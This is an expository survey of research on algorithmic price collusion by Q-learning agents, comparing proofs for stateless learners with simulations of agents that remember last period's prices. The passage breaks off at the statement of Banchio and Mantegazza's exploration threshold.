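# Algorithmic collusion with and without states: why most proofs cover stateless agents

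## Pricing games, learning agents and what a state is

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing firms let learning software set their prices and the software keeps those prices above the competitive level, although nobody instructed it to and the programs do not communicate. Much of the evidence comes from computer simulations. In the best-known ones, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), each program looks at last period's prices before setting the next one. Theorists seeking proofs have mostly studied simpler programs, which keep one running estimate of profit for each price and use no other information to choose. According to *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023), researchers usually fall back on simplified versions because several programs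 learning at once produce very complex dynamics, even in very small games.

What a program observes before it acts, and can base its action on, is its state. A program without one is stateless, or memoryless.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

A stage game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff for each player that depends on everybody's actions. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). For pricing, read "cooperate" as charging a high price and "defect" as undercutting. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a player gets R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 the game looks like this, the row player's payoff coming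 first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of actions from which neither player can gain by changing its action alone.

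In a repeated game, the same players play the stage game many times, with no known last round. Each player values the discounted sum of its payoffs, where a payoff t periods ahead counts δ<sup>t</sup> as much as one today. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and can also be read as the probability of another round. Players can now base today's action on what happened before. For example, a version of grim trigger that needs only one period of memory cooperates if both players cooperated last period and defects otherwise. Against this strategy, a player who always cooperates earns 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 5 at once and 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half here.

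The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this observation to John Nash's comments on a draft of the 1952 report about the first experiments with the game. The same construction works for prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the market and the firms' patience, a one-period grim trigger built around a collusive price is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by departing from it after any history, including one in which a firm has already cheated.

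### Competing on price and on quantity

In Bertrand competition, which Joseph Bertrand described in 1883, firms set prices simultaneously and buyers decide how much to buy. If the products are identical, the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market, so firms undercut each other until the price reaches marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A learning program needs a finite list of prices, so Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, let two firms choose from a fine grid that starts just above cost and split the market equally if they tie. The unique strict Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge the lowest price on the grid. If the products differ, a firm that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers, and the Nash price is above cost even without collusion.

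In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the price depends on the total. Weisstein's *Cournot Competition* gives the standard result that total output is higher than a monopolist's but lower than under perfect competition. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their joint output. In equilibrium each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they colluded by cutting output to 3 units each, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. But then either firm could raise its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25, which is the prisoner's dilemma again with more actions.

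A supra-competitive price is one above the stage game's Nash equilibrium price, as in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). For differentiated products, this benchmark can be far above marginal cost.

### Q-learning with a state and without one

Q-learning comes from the theory of a single decision-maker. In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, and they do not change over time. For example, when a shop sells off a limited stock, the state is the number of units left, the action is today's price, the reward is today's revenue, and the next state is the number of units left at closing. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The agent tries to find the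 policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

If the agent knew all the probabilities it could compute that policy. Q-learning does without them. The agent keeps a table in which the entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each period it revises the one entry that it has just used:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

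The new value is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α is the weight on the fresh estimate, and all other entries stay the same. The agent has to try actions that look bad to find out whether they are, so it usually follows an ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest Q-value in the current state, and with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random.

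Now delete the state. What remains is the update that Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, and most other theoretical work on stateless Q-learners start from:

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a) + \alpha\left[r_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(a')\right]$$

The table now has only one number per action. With states, the last term depends on s′, which the agent's action helps determine, so an action can be worth taking because of the state it leads to. Without states, the last term is the same whichever action the agent has just taken. The discount factor is still in the formula, but no action can get credit for leading to higher future rewards.

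### Why one learner converges and two may not

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that a single agent's estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must have an infinite sum, so that the agent can overcome bad initial estimates, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. A rate of 1/(n + 1) at the n-th visit meets both conditions. The constant learning rate common in pricing simulations doesn't, and the estimates keep fluctuating when rewards are random.

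Their proof relies on a fixed environment. It represents each step the agent has taken as a card recording the state, action, reward and next state, with the cards stacked in order. Watkins and Dayan define an artificial decision process that replays cards drawn from this deck, built so that its optimal values are exactly the agent's current Q-values. As the deck grows, its rewards and transitions approach those of the real process, so the Q-values approach the real process's optimal values. This step requires every card to be a fair sample from the same process.

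When the rival is also learning, an agent's old cards can mislead it. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma has many cards from a time when its rival nearly always cooperated, so that cooperating earned close to 3. The rival goes on learning and now cooperates one time in ten, so cooperating is worth only 0.3 a period, but the old cards still average close to 3. New cards will eventually outweigh them, but by then the rival may have changed again, partly in response to what the agent did. This problem is called non-stationarity, and Calvano and colleagues see it as the root reason that there are no general convergence results for Q-learning in games. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that if the rival stopped learning and fixed its action, a stateless Q-learner would find its best response.

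The right description of several agents in a changing environment is a Markov game, in which rewards and the next state depend on the current state and the actions of all agents. A Markov game in which only one agent's choices matter is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a stage game. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought the idea into machine learning and called training two Q-learners against each other "not mathematically justified". He also tried it in a small football game on a grid. One of the resulting policies won 99.5 percent of its completed games against a random opponent and 76 percent against a hand-written one, but none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Two Q-learners can converge and even play well, but the single-agent theorem does not guarantee that they will, and good results against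 some opponents are weak evidence that they have found an equilibrium.

### Recent history as the state

When a shop sells from a dwindling stock, the stock that remains is a natural state. A repeated pricing game has the same stage game every period and no stock to track, so agents can condition only on what the players did in earlier periods. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe the history of play as the analogue of a state in a repeated game. The full history grows every period, but an agent that stores what it learns in a table needs a fixed number of rows, so researchers show it only the last k periods.

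With one period of memory, the prisoner's dilemma has four states: CC, CD, DC and DD. A pricing game in which n firms choose among m prices and remember k periods has m<sup>nk</sup> states. Two firms with 15 prices and one period of memory therefore face 225 states, and each agent has 3,375 entries to learn, compared with 15 for a stateless agent. A second period of memory raises the number to 759,375. The state can also include information other than prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), where demand fluctuates, agents observe current demand as well as past prices, which the paper includes so that agents can detect and punish a deviation.

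Grim trigger is a policy over the four states of the prisoner's dilemma that plays C after CC and D after the other three. It is a reward-punishment strategy, a policy that keeps prices high after high prices and lowers them, temporarily or permanently, after a rival undercuts. A stateless agent cannot represent any such policy because its table has only one row, so it must act the same after CC as after CD.

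Two stateless agents charging a high price are not in equilibrium, in either the stage game or the repeated game, if undercutting would be profitable. Either could undercut and earn the extra profit without changing what its rival does in the next period. If stateless learners nevertheless keep prices high, the cause must lie in the learning itself, in what the agents have not tried or have estimated wrongly.

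A stateless agent does respond to undercutting, because undercutting lowers its profits and so its estimates, but the response is a poor punishment. Without exploration, an agent with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 that values cooperation at 25 and defection at 20 will cooperate. If its rival starts to defect in every period, the agent earns 0 each time, and its estimate for cooperation falls by 1% a period, first to 24.75 and then to about 24.5. The estimate drops below 20 only after 23 periods, and the agent then switches to defection. Two periods later, its estimate for defection has fallen below its estimate for cooperation, so it goes back to cooperating even though its rival is still defecting. A sudden collapse in demand that cut its payoffs in the same way would have caused the same moves.

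### High prices and punishment are different things

Many economists reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme. Calvano and colleagues take this view, following the economist Joseph Harrington, because such a scheme can make the high price an equilibrium, whereas a high price without one may only mean that the programs have failed to optimise. Others use the word more loosely. Xu and Zhao call it algorithmic collusion whenever a learning algorithm's expected payoffs exceed those of the strict Nash equilibrium, and Bertrand and colleagues call any strategy other than "always defect" collusive. A theorem that "agents learn to collude" can therefore mean different things, depending on the definition used.

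The distinction matters because simulations fairly easily produce high prices without punishment. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learners restricted output in settings with no punishment mechanism. Calvano and colleagues read those results as showing that agents with no memory that maximized only current profit restricted output even more, which is the opposite of what a theory based on punishment would predict.

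*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports simulations of stateless Q-learners in a Bertrand duopoly. As the exploration rate increases, the degree of collusion first falls, as one would expect if poor learning caused the high prices. At high exploration rates it rises again because agents that act at random more often also pick high prices more often, so the measured "collusion" in that range does not reflect anything the agents have learned.

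According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), real punishment responds to departures from an agreed path, tracks the opponent it is meant to discipline, and makes deviating unprofitable. One of the study's tests put 2,048 trained Q-learning agents against an opponent programmed to play grim trigger, which switches permanently to low prices once it is undercut. An agent that had learned to respect this threat should have kept its price high, but 1,577 of them (77 percent) undercut the opponent within four periods. High prices between two trained agents therefore do not prove that either has learned to punish or to be deterred by punishment.

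### The other meaning of "state"

The literature also uses the word "state" in a second sense, and the two senses conflict most often in work on stateless agents. Xu and Zhao define the state of their system as the two agents' Q-vectors. This definition suits a proof because the agents' current estimates and the odds of exploration determine the probabilities of every possible next set of estimates, so the system is a Markov chain and the theory of Markov chains applies to it. Banchio and Mantegazza likewise stack all agents' estimates into a single vector and study how it changes, though they do not call it a state.

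Only the analyst can observe this object, because each agent has access only to its own table. A claim that some collusive state is "absorbing", meaning that the system never leaves it once there, can therefore be about agents that are stateless in the ordinary sense. Calling all the Q-values together "joint estimates" is safer, because it reserves "state" for what an agent observes before it acts.

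In the prisoner's dilemma, two stateless agents hold four estimates in total, two each, and nothing else about the past affects what happens next. If each agent remembers one period, there are sixteen estimates. Those sixteen are not enough to predict the next move, because it also depends on which of the four states the agents are in, and their own actions keep changing that state.

In online learning theory, "stateless" describes the problem, not the learner. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls the classical model stateless because an action affects only the current round's payoff. A repeated prisoner's dilemma against a grim-trigger player does not fit that model, whether or not the learner has memory, because one defection lowers every later payoff.

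## Simulated pricing agents that remember the last prices

### What pricing software responds to

Sellers use pricing software largely because it can change prices as conditions change. *Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) lists faster reactions to demand among the software's advantages, along with better inventory management, which reduces waste of perishable stock. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that shifts in demand and supply move the equilibrium price, so a seller needs software that adapts. Even a monopolist would want to take stock, demand and costs into account when setting prices, because they all change what a given price will earn.

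In a repeated pricing game, today's demand depends only on today's prices, so a rival's last price is worth remembering only because it helps predict what the rival will do next. Sellers can easily get this information. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon's interface for sellers returns the current and past prices of any product, and they cite a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. Firms typically don't disclose how their software works, so it is harder to tell how those programs use rivals' prices.

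Some simulations include stock. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023), learning algorithms operate batteries whose remaining charge limits what an operator can sell. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes a model by Friedrich and co-authors in which agents see both the last prices and the remaining inventories. Prices in that model also rose above the competitive level, but when an agent undercut, the others' reaction was mild and hardly affected its profit.

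Fluctuating costs raise a further problem, which Calvano and colleagues left for later work. Suppose a firm's costs are part of its own state but not of its rival's. When the firm lowers its price, the rival cannot tell whether the firm's costs have fallen or the firm is trying to take the rival's customers, so it doesn't know whether the price cut calls for punishment.

### Two firms, fifteen prices, one remembered period

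The 2020 experiment avoids these complications. Two firms with identical costs sell differentiated products, nothing about the market changes, and the state is simply the pair of prices from the period before. Firm i sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

where a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> measure the quality of the two products, a<sub>0</sub> the appeal of buying neither, and μ how different buyers find them. With the baseline values (quality 2, cost 1, a<sub>0</sub> = 0, μ = 0.25), the Nash price is about 1.47 and earns each firm 0.22 a period. The monopoly price is about 1.92 and earns each firm 0.34. The fifteen feasible prices run from just below the first to just above the second, which gives each agent the 225 states and 3,375 Q-values mentioned earlier. The discount factor is 0.95.

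Each agent starts with the Q-values that would be right if its rival chose prices at random, which is what the rival does at first. The exploration rate then declines as

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of β, up to 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, with each of 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. Most of their detailed results come from one combination, with a learning rate α of 0.15 and β = 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. An agent with this β still picks its price at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, and 2 percent of the time after a million. Random exploration alone updates each Q-value about 20 times on average.

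No theorem establishes when such a pair has finished learning, so the experiment uses a practical rule. A session ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods at most. Nearly all sessions met the first condition, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

The main outcome is the profit gain, which later papers call the Collusion Index:

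$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm after convergence, and π<sup>N</sup> and π<sup>M</sup> are the profits at the Nash and monopoly prices. The index is 0 for competition and 1 for full collusion. It lay between 70 and 90 percent across the whole range of parameters and averaged 85 percent for the combination above. Changes to the market lowered it, some of them a good deal:

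| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Baseline, two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Random demand that agents cannot observe, smaller and larger shocks | 80% and 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 feasible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

When a firm enters and leaves the market, the agents' state also records whether that firm is present, which makes their tables larger. The environment also becomes less predictable, and undercutting is profitable in a sizable fraction of cases.

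In about half of the baseline sessions, both agents ended up playing a best response to each other along the path they followed. The average agent lost only 0.2 percent of its payoff by not playing a best response. Best responses were much rarer after histories that seldom occur, and the pairs hardly ever reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

When Calvano and colleagues also took away the agents' memory, the profit gain fell to little more than the coarse price grid can produce by itself, which is up to 12 percent. Keeping the memory but cutting the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the gain to 16 percent. They concluded that the agents price more or less competitively when that is the only equilibrium. From this they inferred that the high prices in the baseline must come from strategies that use memory, an inference that critics dispute.

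### Forcing an agent to undercut

To observe those strategies, the experimenters let a pair of agents converge, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both learned policies set prices again. If the pair has settled on 1.78, a cut to about 1.60 raises the cheater's profit by roughly a tenth for that period, given the demand function above. In the next period, the other agent lowers its price by about 13 percent, to 1.54, and the cheater also prices low. The punishment usually ends within five to seven periods.

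After counting the initial gain from the price cut, the cheater loses 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits. At a discount factor of 0.95, discounted profits total about 20 periods of profit, so the loss is 60 to 80 percent of one period's profit. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

When the forced cut was small, both agents then charged even less than the cheater had. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment might overshoot like this, but a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not. Grim trigger never appeared. Their explanation is that agents who experiment will eventually undercut by accident, and a pair playing grim trigger would then be stuck at low prices until both happened to experiment their way out.

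A simpler rule can produce the same pattern. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learners in a stylised market adopt win-stay, lose-shift. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player following this rule cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous period and defects otherwise. If one of two such players defects, both defect in the next period and cooperate in the one after.

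### The shape of a learned policy

With 225 states, the policies are too complicated to read off like this, but they can still be drawn as a graph. Once exploration stops, each state leads to exactly one next state, the pair of prices that the agents charge next. An arrow connects each state to the next. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) call this a strategy graph.

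In the prisoner's dilemma, two win-stay, lose-shift players give a graph in which CD and DC lead to DD, DD leads to CC, and CC leads back to itself. Two players who always defect give a star, in which all four states lead directly to DD. The attractor, where play ends up, has two incoming arrows in the first graph and four in the second. The graphs also differ in maximum betweenness. A state's betweenness is the number of states, including itself, whose path to the attractor passes through it, and the maximum is taken over states outside the attractor. It is 3 for win-stay, lose-shift, because every path to CC runs through DD, and 1 for the star.

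Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculated these measures for the 101 Nash equilibria of a three-price version of the same market, and then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners on fifteen prices with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Maximum betweenness correlated with the Collusion Index at 0.94 among the equilibria and 0.67 among the learned policies. The number of arrows into the attractor correlated with the index at −0.83 and −0.67. In the most collusive runs at a discount factor of 0.95 (those with an index above 0.8), 223 of the 224 states outside the attractor in the median graph led back to the high price through a single one of those states.

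An authority could compute these measures by querying a frozen copy of each firm's pricing program, without knowing demand or costs. This may be more informative than checking the program's inputs. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, checking whether the inputs include rivals' prices might not be enough to detect collusion.

The graph does not show prices, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn give no cutoff above which a policy counts as suspicious. Their measures also fail to detect grim trigger, because play never returns to the high price after a deviation. Of the 28 equilibria they class as competitive, 27 contain a collusive price protected in this way. The measures would also fail to detect two stateless agents stuck at a high price, since their graph is a star whatever they charge.

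### Is the punishment an artefact?

The economist Xavier Lambin and several co-authors deny that punishment keeps the prices high. Abada and Lambin suggested that seeming collusion could come from imperfect exploration, and Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, explains how. Each agent forms its early estimates while the other is experimenting. The fifteen prices in the market above average 1.70, so each agent first learns against a rival that charges, on average, far more than the Nash price of 1.47. Both agents then explore less and less at the same time. Estimates change slowly, and an agent that seldom experiments has few chances to discover that its old estimates are wrong and that undercutting would raise its profit. Both can therefore settle on high prices by mistake. On this account, the reaction to a forced price cut comes from the same slow learning and does not keep prices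 high.

Lambin's main evidence is a replication of the 2020 experiment with memoryless agents, in which prices still ended up above the competitive level although the agents could not punish anyone. In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) forced agents to raise their prices instead of cutting them, and price wars still followed. Some pairs converged to outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from those. A cartel would have no obvious reason to do either. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, adds simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

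Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), before some of these papers had appeared in their final form. They attribute high prices among memoryless agents to a way of exploring called optimistic initialization. All Q-values start higher than any price can earn, so each price the agent tries earns less than its Q-value, and the agent moves on to the next without any randomness. In a market with identical products and a unit cost of 1, memoryless agents that explored this way converged to high prices. Agents with neutral starting values and random exploration, as in the 2020 experiment, almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest feasible price above cost.

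The same paper then gave the agents one period of memory and varied their patience, as measured by the discount factor. Under random exploration, prices were competitive at low discount factors and rose with the discount factor until the agents earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits. Under optimistic initialization, prices were high even when the agents put almost no weight on future profit. This would be expected if random exploration leads to strategies based on future punishment. The comparison isn't entirely clean because, as the 2020 paper points out, the discount factor also changes how quickly new information displaces old. Patient agents therefore differ from impatient ones in how they learn as well as in how much weight they put on future profit.

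Calvano and colleagues answer that punished price rises are compatible with genuine collusion, because the grim trigger strategy punishes them too. They concede that it is puzzling for agents to learn such punishment by trial and error.

In another experiment from 2020, the experimenters paired converged agents with new partners and switched exploration off. The average profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent before recovering. Agents that merely overrated high prices would have kept charging them with any partner, so the high prices evidently depended on how the original partners responded to each other. This doesn't show that the threat of punishment sustained those prices. In the earlier test, most trained agents undercut a grim-trigger opponent, which suggests that many agents learn to react to a rival's price cuts but don't learn to avoid cuts that the rival will punish.

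The remaining disagreement is largely about size. Both sides find prices above the competitive level when memoryless agents play in the original market, but the 2020 paper attributes nearly all of the excess to the price grid. The proofs in the following sections show that stateless agents can reach high prices through their learning dynamics alone. It is still an open question whether the same dynamics account for most of the 85 percent among agents with memory.

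### Penalising retaliation

One way to find out whether retaliation matters is to discourage it and see what happens to prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) discourages retaliation in the same market, with the aim of preventing collusion. Its method, CURB, compares the prices an agent charges after its rival has undercut with those it charges otherwise. It measures the difference by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two price distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An agent that always answers undercutting with 1.54 and otherwise always charges 1.78 has a distance of 1. CURB multiplies the distance by a penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. It also gives the agent invented experiences in which it undercuts and nobody retaliates.

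Without intervention, the Collusion Index was 0.88. A penalty strength of 0.05 made little difference, 0.1 reduced collusion somewhat, and 0.2 reduced the index to 0.003. In a Cournot market, λ = 0.5 reduced the index to zero. The method also substantially reduced collusion among agents that use neural networks instead of tables.

The invented experiences alone left the index near its original level. They should have lowered it if agents kept prices high only because they had never found out that undercutting pays. This counts in favour of retaliation as a real cause, unless the agents' genuine experience outweighed the invented kind. But the penalty alone removed only part of the collusion, so some of the high prices survived even when retaliation was penalised.

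Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that with two agents and a large enough λ, no equilibrium sustained by punishment can be a resting point of the learning process. The theorem does not guarantee competitive prices, because two agents that always charge the monopoly price never retaliate and so incur no penalty. They therefore added the invented experiences, for which they have no proof. The theorem also requires λ to be at least as large as the whole range of possible one-period profits. If profits stay in their original units, that range is about 0.33 in this market, so the theorem does not cover the successful setting of 0.2.

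### Learning in thousands of periods instead of a million

Even if the collusion is genuine, Q-learners may take too long to reach it. If prices change once an hour, a million periods last 114 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaces the Q-learners' tables with an average-reward soft actor-critic, which trains two neural networks. The critic estimates how much each price is worth given last period's prices, and the actor turns last period's prices into a probability distribution over the next price. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas a Q-learner updates only one table entry. The agent also learns where to experiment, instead of exploring at the same rate everywhere.

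"Average-reward" means that the agents maximise long-run profit per period without discounting. Frick avoids discounting for practical reasons, because even a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour compounds to about 10<sup>−77</sup> over a year, and a factor much closer to 1 causes numerical problems.

After 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30 percent. The Q-learners gained much more, and two agents choosing prices uniformly at random would gain 40 percent. In the forced-deviation test, undercutting was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. That share was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so it is weak evidence of collusion by itself. Better evidence comes from the cases where undercutting was unprofitable after 50,000 periods, because prices in those cases dropped for one period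 and then climbed back gradually. Where undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically hundredths of a percent.

Agents that quickly learn to earn high profits have not necessarily learned to punish deviations. Frick mentions another neural-network method, proximal policy optimisation, that reached profit gains above 80 percent in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally. Pai and colleagues had earlier criticised the wider literature on similar grounds. Six of the nine studies in their table forced an agent to deviate, and only the 2020 experiment showed clear punishment without qualification. They judge that most results from neural-network agents reflect unstable or incomplete learning.

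### Why simulations came before proofs

Calvano and colleagues used simulation because "analytical results seem currently out of reach". The usual analytical tool is stochastic approximation. If agents learn in small steps, the randomness in individual periods roughly averages out, and deterministic equations can describe the path of their estimates. By 2020 researchers had made some progress with this approach for memoryless learners, but Calvano and colleagues knew of no results for ε-greedy Q-learners with memory.

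Memory makes the averaging harder because the average has to run over the states that the agents visit, and how often they visit each one depends on the policies they are still learning. In the baseline market, the equations would have to track 6,750 Q-values, each of which can affect how the others change. Based on what was known about simpler algorithms, Calvano and colleagues expected that such a system would have to be solved numerically, in which case simulating the agents many times is nearly as good. By contrast, two stateless agents in the prisoner's dilemma have four Q-values, which reduce to two if the agents' estimates stay equal and can then be plotted on a plane.

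## Stateless agents in the prisoner's dilemma: proof by a continuous-time approximation

In *Adaptive Algorithms and Collusion via Coupling*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) made this reduction to a plane for a family of prisoner's dilemmas. They replaced two stateless Q-learners with deterministic equations and found a resting point at which both agents cooperate most of the time, although neither can punish the other.

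### The investment game

Each of two agents has two dollars and either invests them in a common pool (C) or keeps them (D). The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally whether or not they paid in. The payoffs are:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2g, 2g | g, 2 + g |
| **D** | 2 + g, g | 2, 2 |

An agent that invests gives up 2 and gets g back from its own contribution, so investing lowers its payoff by 2 − g whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium for every g in the range, but the gain from defecting falls from 0.8 a period when g = 1.2 to 0.2 when g = 1.8.

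Banchio and Mantegazza first simulated the game for 11 values of g, with 100 runs of 100,000 periods per value. They used a learning rate of 0.05, a constant exploration rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and started all estimates above any payoff possible in the game. The agents settled on mutual defection only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with short, irregular bouts of defection.

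### From random updates to a smooth path

What an agent learns in one period depends on chance, because either agent may explore. Banchio and Mantegazza remove this randomness with what they call a fluid approximation. They let the agents play at the ticks of a random clock (a Poisson process) that ticks once per unit of time on average. This changes only the timing of the rounds, and the agents still move simultaneously because they share one clock.

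Next they speed the clock up to n ticks per unit of time and divide each update by n. The expected change per unit of time stays the same, but it now consists of many small steps. As n grows, the randomness of individual rounds averages out, and in the limit the joint estimates follow a smooth path whose rate of change at each moment equals the expected update. A theorem that Kurtz published in 1970 implies that, over any fixed stretch of time, the probability that the random path strays from the smooth one by more than a given distance goes to zero.

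So the approximation suits agents that learn in small steps, and it covers a fixed period at a constant exploration rate. Xu and Zhao reach the opposite result, that stateless agents end up at the Nash equilibrium in the long run, but they assume that exploration falls to zero over time.

The expected update is easy to write down because the agents are stateless. Their current estimates tell us which action each prefers, and the preferences and the exploration rate together give the odds of every pair of actions. Suppose both prefer cooperation. An agent that explores picks each action half the time, so each agent cooperates with probability p = 1 − ε/2 and defects with probability 1 − p = ε/2. Cooperating then earns 2g with probability p and g otherwise, which averages (1 + p)g, and defecting earns 2 + pg on average. Each agent's two estimates move according to

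$$\frac{dQ_C}{dt} = \alpha p\,\big[(1+p)g + \delta Q_C - Q_C\big]$$

$$\frac{dQ_D}{dt} = \alpha(1-p)\,\big[2+pg + \delta Q_C - Q_D\big]$$

Each square bracket contains the expected reward from the action, plus the discounted value of the best action, minus the current estimate. The factor in front of each bracket is the learning rate times the probability that the agent takes that action. With ε = 0.1, the agent cooperates with probability 0.95 and defects with probability 0.05, so its estimate for cooperation adjusts nineteen times as fast as its estimate for defection.

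With g = 1.8 and δ = 0.9, the first equation moves the estimate for cooperation towards 35.1. The second moves the estimate for defection towards 35.3, because defecting earns 0.2 more. Two agents that prefer cooperation will therefore eventually change their preferred action, as the estimate for defection catches up with the estimate for cooperation.

When both agents prefer defection, the roles of the two estimates swap, and the equations do have a resting point. For the same parameters, the estimates at that point are about 20.9 for defection and 20.7 for cooperation.

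### What happens where the preferred action switches

An ε-greedy agent cooperates 95 percent of the time when its estimate for cooperation is slightly above its estimate for defection, and 5 percent of the time when it is slightly below. This abrupt change in behaviour makes the equations of motion jump, but Kurtz's theorem requires them to change gradually. The theorem therefore applies to a path only while the path stays inside a region where the preferred actions are fixed.

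For the boundary itself, Banchio and Mantegazza turn to Filippov's 1988 theory of differential equations with jumps. They also assume that the two agents start with identical estimates. In the smooth limit the estimates then stay identical, and the boundary is a line in the plane on which Q<sub>C</sub> = Q<sub>D</sub>. It helps to multiply the common estimate by 1 − δ, which turns it into a payoff per period, v. Working out the two sets of equations at the boundary gives two cut-offs:

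$$v_C = g\left(2-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) - \frac{\varepsilon(2-g)}{2(1-\varepsilon)}, \qquad v_D = 2+\frac{\varepsilon g}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon(2-g)}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

On the side where the agents prefer cooperation, the motion points towards the boundary if v is above v<sub>C</sub>. On the side where they prefer defection, it points towards the boundary if v is above v<sub>D</sub>. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the cut-offs are about 3.50 and 2.10, which divide the boundary as follows:

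- Below 2.10 the motion on both sides points away, so no path from elsewhere ever arrives.
- Between 2.10 and 3.50, a path that arrives from the defection side passes straight through and the agents start to cooperate.
- Above 3.50 the motion on both sides points inwards, so a path that reaches the boundary cannot get off it and has to slide along it.

Filippov's solution describes the sliding with a weighted average of the two sets of equations, since either set alone would push the path back across the boundary. If F<sub>C</sub> and F<sub>D</sub> are the motions on the two sides, the path follows τF<sub>C</sub> + (1 − τ)F<sub>D</sub>, with τ chosen so that the path moves only along the boundary. Real agents with small steps would move back and forth across the boundary, and τ is the share of time for which cooperation is the preferred action.

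*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) applies the same method to ε-greedy Q-learners in the donation game, in which a player can give up c of its own payoff to raise the other's by b. The investment game is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g.

### The threshold for exploration

The main result, Proposition 1, compares the exploration rate with a threshold:

$$\underline{\varepsilon}(g) = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

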